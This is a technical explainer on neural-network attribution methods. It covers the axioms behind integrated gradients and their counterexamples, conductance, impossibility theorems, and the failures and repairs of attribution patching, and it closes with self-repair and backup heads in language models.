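Since many methods are complete, Sundararajan and colleagues used further axioms to argue for integrated gradients. One was linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. They claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, which means that two interchangeable inputs with equal values always get equal attributions. Later work found counterexamples to both claims.

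The first claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, where costs never fall when someone demands more and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, so negative scores are legitimate. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn show that a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms, although the theorem covers only paths on which each input moves in one direction. They repair the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move towards their final values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and this one are exactly the averages over one-directional paths.

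Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim with a path that is straight whenever two inputs start equal and end equal, and curved otherwise. Symmetry restricts the path only in the first case, so this path satisfies symmetry even though it is not always straight.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then found several sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. According to one result, among methods that use a single one-directional path, it is the only one that preserves symmetry and gives the same scores when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another set includes proportionality, which requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs.

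Whether these axioms are desirable depends on the purpose. For example, the function F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 2¹⁰¹ at the input (2, 2). The Shapley value gives half of the output to each input, since the output is zero if either one is at its baseline. Integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the second division, but they doubt that one method is best for every purpose.

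The corrected theorems do not help when the outputs are equal, because the method they single out assigns zero to both inputs when the inputs change from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The Shapley value detects that switch, and it also satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom.

### Too much credit from flat stretches

Integrated gradients can also make the opposite error, giving large scores for a part of the path where the output hardly changes. Miglani and colleagues measured this in 2020 with a method they call Split IG, which cuts the path where the output has made 90% of its total rise and calculates attributions for each part separately. By completeness, the attributions from the steep part before the cut add up to 90% of the change in output, and those from the flat part after it add up to 10%. The attributions from the flat part were still up to 2.5 times as large overall as those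 from the steep part.

The flat part can still have the larger scores because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, +30 and −29 add up to 1. In Inception-v3, the network with the highest ratio, the flat part's attributions were about 1.6 times as large as the steep part's even when the cut between them came at 99% of the rise. The complete map also resembled the flat part's map more closely than the steep part's, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.63 (1 would mean the same pattern).

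Some of these scores may reflect real effects that cancel, like the −1 and +1 for h₁ + h₂. But Miglani and colleagues found that leaving out the flat part made the explanations better at identifying the pixels that mattered for the output. They measured this by the gap in output between erasing the lowest-ranked pixels first and erasing the highest-ranked pixels first. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 with the steep part alone and 0.249 with the whole path.

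Other researchers have changed the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several versions, including Guided Integrated Gradients, which first moves the inputs with the smallest gradients, and Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Changing the path or the baseline preserves completeness, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

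Weighting some parts of the path more heavily than others generally does not, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) explains. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply the gradient at each point by g′(α), the rate at which the output is changing there. They state that their method keeps the axioms of integrated gradients, including completeness, but its attributions add up to

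∫₀¹ g′(α)² dα

instead of g(1) − g(0). For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x going from 0 to 2, g′ is 2 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second. The attribution is therefore 2, although the output rises by only 1.

Walker and colleagues report that their method outperforms integrated gradients, Split IG and two other methods on standard tests with three image classifiers. These tests add or delete pixels and measure how the output responds, so ignoring a change that leaves the output the same does not lower a method's score. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂ and the units move from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The output is constant along the path, so g′ is always zero and their method assigns zero to both units, while integrated gradients assigns −1 and +1. The weighting removes noise from parts of the path where the output is flat, but it also removes evidence of internal changes that cancel.

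### Scores for hidden units

The same approach can divide credit among units inside the network. As the input moves in a straight line from baseline to final value, each hidden unit follows its own course. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a unit's conductance as the share of integrated gradients that flows through it. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplify the formula for a unit h to

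conductance = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × dh/dα dα.

At each step along the path, the formula multiplies the output's sensitivity to the unit by the change in the unit's activation, then adds up the results. This is the same as applying integrated gradients to the hidden layer along the path its activations take.

The conductances of a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′) if the whole signal passes through that layer. A single feed-forward block in a transformer does not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information around it.

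Conductance does not reliably measure how much a unit changed. It is zero if the output never responds to the unit or if the unit's activation never changes, and Dhamdhere and colleagues regard both properties as desirable. A unit that rises from 0 to 1,000 therefore has zero conductance if the output never responds to it. A unit can also have nonzero conductance when its activation is the same for the baseline and the input. For example, if a unit rises by 1 while the output's sensitivity to it is 1, then returns to its starting value while that sensitivity is zero, its conductance is 1.

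Dhamdhere and colleagues tested several measures on the Inception image classifier with 100 photographs. They scored the classifier's filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places. For each measure, they took the ten highest-scoring filters per image and compared the scores with how far the output fell when they ablated each filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They think ablating filters one at a time favours gradient times activation, because this kind of ablation resembles taking a gradient. The correlation was 0.07 for activation alone, so among the most active filters, the strength of activation barely predicted the effect on the output.

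Completeness guarantees that the scores for a whole layer add up to the change in output, but not that the scores for some of its neurons add up to the effect of resetting only those neurons. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested this in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons that differed most from their reference values, then compared the actual change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer they tested, the average error was 43% smaller for DeepLIFT than for conductance. Both methods are complete, yet their scores predicted different changes for the same group of neurons, and neither prediction was exact.

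### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

A score of zero can also mislead, because the output may still be sensitive to the feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a score shows how the output would respond to a small change in a feature's value. They cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' measured survival.

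Three functions of one input show why this inference can fail. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1, so completeness alone determines the score:

| Function | Score, F(1) − F(0) | Output near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F(x) = 0 | 0 | Never changes |
| F(x) = 10 × \|x − 0.5\| − 5 | 0 | Rises steeply with x |
| F(x) = min(5, 10x) | 5 | Does not change |

The first two functions have the same score but behave differently near the input. The first and third differ only by a constant near the input, but have different scores.

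Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Their results cover every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here requires only that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Their proof uses models that depend on only one feature near the input and are simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they can construct a model that has both. The set of possible models must be rich enough to contain such functions, as it is for reasonably large ReLU networks, and the baseline must include points outside the region near the input.

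Suppose someone uses only the score to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output ignores this feature" and "the output rises with it". For each behaviour, take the lowest probability of a correct decision across all the models that show it. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin flip also reaches 1, with 0.5 for each behaviour.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not cover restricted families such as linear models, for which these methods work well. But errors can be common even in a very simple family. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, and evaluate them at x = 1. For a range of baselines, the score has the wrong sign with probability between 25% and 50%.

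They also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores could predict how the output responds to small changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. For a small enough change, the gradient is guaranteed to distinguish features that affect the output from those that don't, but complete and linear methods have no such guarantee.

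*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem is unsurprising because it shows only that a simple linear summary cannot describe a complicated function. The paper presents its own impossibility results for much simpler functions. The objection does not dispute that the theorem is true, and researchers do interpret scores near zero in the way the theorem rules out.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then testing the model directly. In one of their examples, the question is whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs on randomly chosen values would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This method can answer questions about the output without using attributions.

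## Why does attribution patching miss components that affect a language model's output?

Activation patching measures a component's effect on the output exactly, but large models have too many components to test them all this way. For one prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B, and testing each one would need a separate run of the model. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. The estimate can be close to zero for a component whose true effect is large.

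### A straight-line estimate

Let h be a component's activation on the normal prompt, and let δ be the change that the patch makes to it. Taylor's theorem gives the output score after the patch:

F(h + δ) = F(h) + δ · ∂F/∂h + terms in δ² and higher powers.

The true effect is F(h + δ) − F(h). Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the difference:

estimated effect = δ · ∂F/∂h.

In other words, it assumes that the score keeps changing at its current rate for the whole length of the patch.

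The method needs one run on each of the two prompts to collect the activations, plus one backward pass to compute the gradients for every activation in the model. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, Nanda compares this with patching each attention head separately in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position takes 120,000 runs. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two runs, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four runs, a 30,000-fold reduction.

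Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to find candidate components, which researchers would then test with activation patching. These tests reveal which components the estimate overrates, but researchers never test components with estimates near zero, so they miss any that matter. Nanda and Kramár et al. therefore worry more about missed components than about false alarms.

Attribution patching can miss every component if the output score is poorly chosen. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes this problem for the KL divergence from the unpatched model's output. This divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. The estimated effect of every component is therefore zero, whatever its true effect.

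Normalisation can also make attribution patching give zero for a patch that changes the output. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block uses it. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the rescaled vector unchanged, and the true effect on that block is zero. Reversing the vector also reverses the rescaled vector, which may change the output completely. Attribution patching gives zero for both patches because the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. In experiments on GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for attention heads and most layers, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward block.

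### When attention has saturated

An attention head decides how much weight to give each earlier token by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. The comparisons produce scores, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

where s is the token's score relative to all the others combined. Like a token's probability, this weight has a slope of w(1 − w), so it flattens near 0 and 1.

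Suppose s is 8 on the normal prompt, so the weight is 0.9997, and a patch lowers s to −2, where the weight is 0.12. If the output score falls by 5 for each unit of lost weight, the patch's true effect is −4.40. But attribution patching uses the slope of the weight at s = 8, which is only 0.000335, so it estimates the effect as 5 × 0.000335 × (−10), or about −0.02.

Kramár and colleagues fix this failure by recalculating the softmax. For a query, they compute the exact new attention weights from the patched query and the original keys, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output score with respect to those weights. In the example, this gives the correct result, 5 × (0.12 − 0.9997) ≈ −4.40.

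Keys are harder, because a key affects the attention weights at every later position. Recomputing all the weights for each key takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key changes only one score per query, and the weights on the other tokens stay in proportion to one another, so a shortcut can find the new weights in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the length. Correcting for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

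The test used Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The model had to name Spain as the country of Barcelona, and the patches came from a prompt about Beijing and China. Plain attribution patching missed many important queries and keys, including many whose patch caused a large change in attention. Recalculating the softmax accounted for most of the improvement over plain attribution patching for attention components on this prompt.

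### When two effects nearly cancel

If a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in estimating either one can hide the component's total effect.

Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +5.0 and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, as −4.95, the estimated total is +0.05, a tenth of the true value. If it underestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10% instead, as −4.05, the estimated total is +0.95, nearly twice the true value.

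GradDrop, the fix that Kramár and colleagues propose, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every path through that layer. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, because the estimate from dropping the component's own layer is always zero.

In a 12-layer model, suppose the neuron's whole indirect effect goes through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves only the direct effect, 5.0. Dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.05. The GradDrop score is

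(5.0 + 0 + 10 × 0.05) / 11 = 0.5.

The score matches the true effect only by coincidence, since the same neuron in a 24-layer model would score about 0.27. But both scores are well above 0.05, so the neuron is more likely to be tested.

On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect, so later layers cancelled most of the direct effect of these two neurons. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain why attribution patching missed it, although two indirect paths could also cancel each other.

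Kramár and colleagues call the combined repairs AtP\* and recommend it for studying a single pair of prompts. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many pairs, because near-cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend only the softmax repair for attention components in that case, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components it ranked low. They compare the average effect of the groups that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't, and calculate an upper limit on the effect that any missed component is likely to have. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up.

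### Correcting for curvature

AtP\* targets two specific failures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, look for a general correction in the part of the Taylor series that attribution patching leaves out. They split the error into two parts:

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the component's activation. δᵀHδ measures how sharply the score curves in the direction of the patch. If the curvature changes smoothly along the patch, the size of the remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch and L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes.

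The Hessian H with respect to a large activation vector would be too big to compute in full, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which takes one extra backward pass. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate removes the first part of the error and leaves only Φ.

The same number shows when to distrust the original estimate. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|),

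which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. Despite its name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. When R is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

For example, attribution patching underestimates an attention head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names in the Mary-and-John task. The head's true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises its rank to 12th and the estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the true effect. R is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3, so the score correctly flags the head.

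R is useful but imprecise as a general warning. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. R worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects, so it is less useful to anyone looking for small effects.

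### Where does the error come from?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of attribution patching's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the patched component. They compared the curvature of the whole network's response with that of the patched neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

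This comparison does not settle how much the neuron itself contributes. For a neuron with input z and output f(z), the chain rule gives

network-level curvature = F′ × f″(z) + F″ × f′(z)²,

where F′ and F″ are the first and second derivatives of the output score with respect to the neuron's output. The local measure is f″(z) alone. It leaves out F′, which varies in size and sign between neurons, so a low correlation is possible even if the first term causes most of the error.

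Another of their results suggests that much of the error comes from the neuron's own activation function. Patching a neuron just before or just after this function has the same true effect, but in Pythia-410M the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after the function for this reason. The Hessian correction includes both terms of the curvature, so it does not depend on which is larger.

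### How much does the correction help?

The correction can fail when a patch is large. In the example of saturated attention, the estimate was −0.02 and the true effect was −4.40. The reliability score R is 5.0, which flags the problem, but the correction only brings the estimate to −0.10. The correction relies on the curvature at s = 8, which is almost as small as the slope there, so it misses most of the steep drop further along.

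Zhang and Wang's solution is to divide the patch into K equal steps and calculate the slope and curvature again at each one. This reduces the limit on the remaining error by a factor of K². With five steps, the example gives:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| Hessian correction, one step | −0.10 |
| Hessian correction, five steps | −4.75 |
| Recalculated softmax | −4.40 |
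| Activation patching (true effect) | −4.40 |

They tested both versions on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table below shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, a random word replaced one word of the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
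| GPT-2 Small, Mary-and-John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary-and-John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mary-and-John | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary-and-John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Five steps removed most of the error in three of the four Mary-and-John tests. In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left errors of 40% or more for the most important heads.

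The results look better across all heads, where the single-step correction reduced the median error by 72% in Pythia-410M, 75% in GPT-2 Small and 90% in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. But the median error was only 4% to 8% before the correction, so we can't learn much about the worst misses from these reductions.

The single-step correction takes almost three times as long as attribution patching. On one graphics processor, the time per prompt rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds for Pythia-410M, and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds for Pythia-2.8B. For the largest models, the correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 processor-hours per task. Applying integrated gradients to each head separately would have taken about 25 processor-days. Correcting only the components that R flags saves time. For GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28%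 of the computation.

A method can also deal with flat regions by changing the path along which it collects gradients. For the connections between components, *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that adjusts to the gradients. It identified the connections behind a behaviour more accurately than earlier methods, but using more than about five steps made the results worse. One likely reason is that the gradients near the end of the path become small and unstable.

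### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that attribution patching's errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. They therefore run activation patching on a small sample of components, chosen to cover the full range of estimates, and find the median error. They add this median to every unchecked estimate, then use their remaining activation patching runs to test the components with the largest estimates.

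With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time to test only the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover about 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

These averages are little help in finding individual misses. Every untested component gets the same adjustment, so one important neuron with an estimate near zero still looks like thousands of unimportant ones. Its effect is measured exactly only if it happens to be in the sample. The largest sample that Zhang and colleagues tried had 128 of the 14,336 neurons in a Gemma layer, so the chance of including a particular neuron is below 1%.

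Errors that recur across prompts are easier to correct, because researchers can learn each component's usual error from earlier prompts. Correcting for this error on factual recall made the estimated average effects of attention heads 75% to 79% less inaccurate in two Qwen models. On the Mary-and-John task, the same correction increased the error by 52% in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had mainly measured heads with large estimated effects, and they think this made the learned errors unrepresentative.

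### When the true effect is zero

All these methods approximate the result of activation patching with less compute. A perfect approximation would therefore assign zero to any component whose patch leaves the output score unchanged, no matter how much the patch changes the component.

In the toy network that outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, for example, h₁ has no effect on the output, and its score stays at zero under all of the repairs. The Hessian correction adds nothing because the curvature is zero, like the gradient. GradDrop also gives zero because no path leads from h₁ to the output. The table below compares true zeros with estimation errors.

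| Case | True effect | Attribution patching | Can a better estimate reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated attention | −4.40 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Effects of +5.0 and −4.5 | +0.5 | +0.05 | Yes |
| Effects of +5.0 and −5.0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| Activation that nothing reads | 0 | 0 | No |

The second and third rows assume that the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%. In the third row, this error is useful because an estimate of −0.5 might lead a researcher to look at the neuron, whereas a perfect estimate would be zero. GradDrop would also give the neuron a nonzero score, because it examines the model with some of the paths removed. But if the researcher then tested the neuron with activation patching, the result would be zero, and the neuron would look like a false positive.

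Nanda describes a similar accident in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching flags backup heads, which compensate for damage to other heads, even if the compensation leaves the output unchanged. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem in their own tests, which treat activation patching results as the correct answer. Activation patching gives a component a low score when later components compensate for the patch, so the tests do not count such a component as missed.

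## What if another part of the network makes up for the change?

Ablating part of a network can have almost no measured effect even when that part contributes to the output, because another part can make up for the change. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, explain this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping one soldier does not save the prisoner, so testing the soldiers one at a time suggests that neither caused the death. Only stopping both shows that they did. This problem can occur even when the measurement is exact, so it differs from the estimation errors that arise when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

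Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes two versions of the problem, using rocks and a bottle. If two rocks hit the bottle together and either would have broken it, philosophers call the result overdetermined. If one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it preemption. The network min(1, i₁ + i₂) is overdetermined at (1, 1), because both inputs are active and either is enough. A small network with a backup illustrates preemption:

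y = h + b + n, where h = 1, b = 1 − h and n = 0.

Here h does the work, b replaces h if h fails, and n does nothing.

| Set to 0 | h | b | n | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h and n | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating any one unit leaves the output at 1. In the unmodified network, the backup unit b and the useless unit n also have the same activation (0) and the same gradient (1), so measuring each unit separately in that network cannot distinguish them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* for any score that depends only on a unit's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect.

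### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers found backups by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of GPT-2 Small's behaviour when completing sentences like the one about Mary and John to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name mover heads, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their activations with averages from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects on the output, and the researchers labelled the top eight "backup name mover heads". Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, while the other four had attended to the names in different ways.

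Gong and colleagues later measured this compensation in more detail. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been offsetting part of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

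Feed-forward blocks behaved similarly. When Wang and colleagues removed any one block except the first, the model still did the task well, but it failed when they removed all the later blocks together.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which rewards the network for working when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways:

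- For the direct effect, they multiplied the layer's output by the unembedding matrix, with the final rescaling step held fixed.
- For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt, let all the later layers respond, and recorded how far the logit moved. They repeated this with 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in late layers. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

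To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and measured the direct effect of every other layer again. In their examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Late feed-forward blocks also responded. In the normal run, many of them lowered the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed, these blocks lowered it less. Two simple formulas show how the responses differ. Let a layer contribute x = u and the output be y = x + f, where f is the later layers' response.

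| Response | f with the layer intact | f with x set to 0 | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u |

The layer's direct effect is u in both rows, and its total effect is zero.

In Chinchilla the compensation was partial. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would have a total effect of about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure.

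Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network and so reward robustness, but they call this a conjecture.

### How common is self-repair, and what causes it?

The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define

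self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes ablating a head with a positive direct effect raised the correct token's logit, so the rest of the network more than made up for the loss.

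One cause is normalisation. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor S, proportional to the vector's length, before it computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop, even though no later head or neuron behaves differently.

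Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel and only normalisation follows a head. When they replaced one head's output there with its output on other text, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens they examined. It was above 1 on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across many layers and models, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this figure rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values before averaging.

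Another cause is that later neurons normally erase part of a head's output, and erase less when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to small sets of neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the final layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

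They also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer revises. Several heads can perform the same task, and the first to do so produces a signal that the task is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head performs the task instead. One result supports this hypothesis. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But other well-known types of head, including those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements, which counts against it.

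Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism. They are less worried about its effect on the search for circuits, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. A component whose effect shrinks by 70% may still stand out. The risk of missing a component is greater if it is borderline, or on narrow tasks where repair is complete.

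### Attention that shifts to another copy

A single attention head can also compensate for a change to its own scores. The head scores the earlier tokens, softmax turns those scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' values. Edin and colleagues give an example with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0], so the output is 1. If an ablation removes the first token's score, softmax moves all the weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the ablation removes both scores.

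Real softmax weights are never exactly zero. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the results are:

| Scores removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.997 |
| First | 0, 0.993, 0.007 | 0.993 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing the first score lowers the output by about 0.003. Removing both lowers it by 0.997.

The gradient is small for the same reason. Let aⱼ be the score of token j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the derivative of the output score F with respect to that weight. Raising aⱼ raises sⱼ at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sₖsⱼ, so

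∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σ sₖsⱼgₖ,

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The other weights add up to 1 − sⱼ, which lets us rewrite this as

∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Each term in the sum is small if token k has little weight or if tokens j and k contribute equally. When every token with substantial weight contributes equally, all the terms are small, so the gradient is close to zero. If "substantial" means a weight above ε, the gradient is at most ε × sⱼ times the sum of |gⱼ − gₖ| over the tokens whose weight is at most ε. In the example with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0], the gradient is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0.

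At a weight of 0.5, softmax is at its steepest, but the first token gains exactly the attention that an identical token loses. This differs from the saturation that affects attribution patching when one token has nearly all the attention. Recalculating the softmax exactly fixes the saturated case, but it doesn't help here because the true effect of changing one score is close to zero.

Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most influential attention weights in several models. They found some on every input, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds that they chose for convenience. But in the cases they found, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

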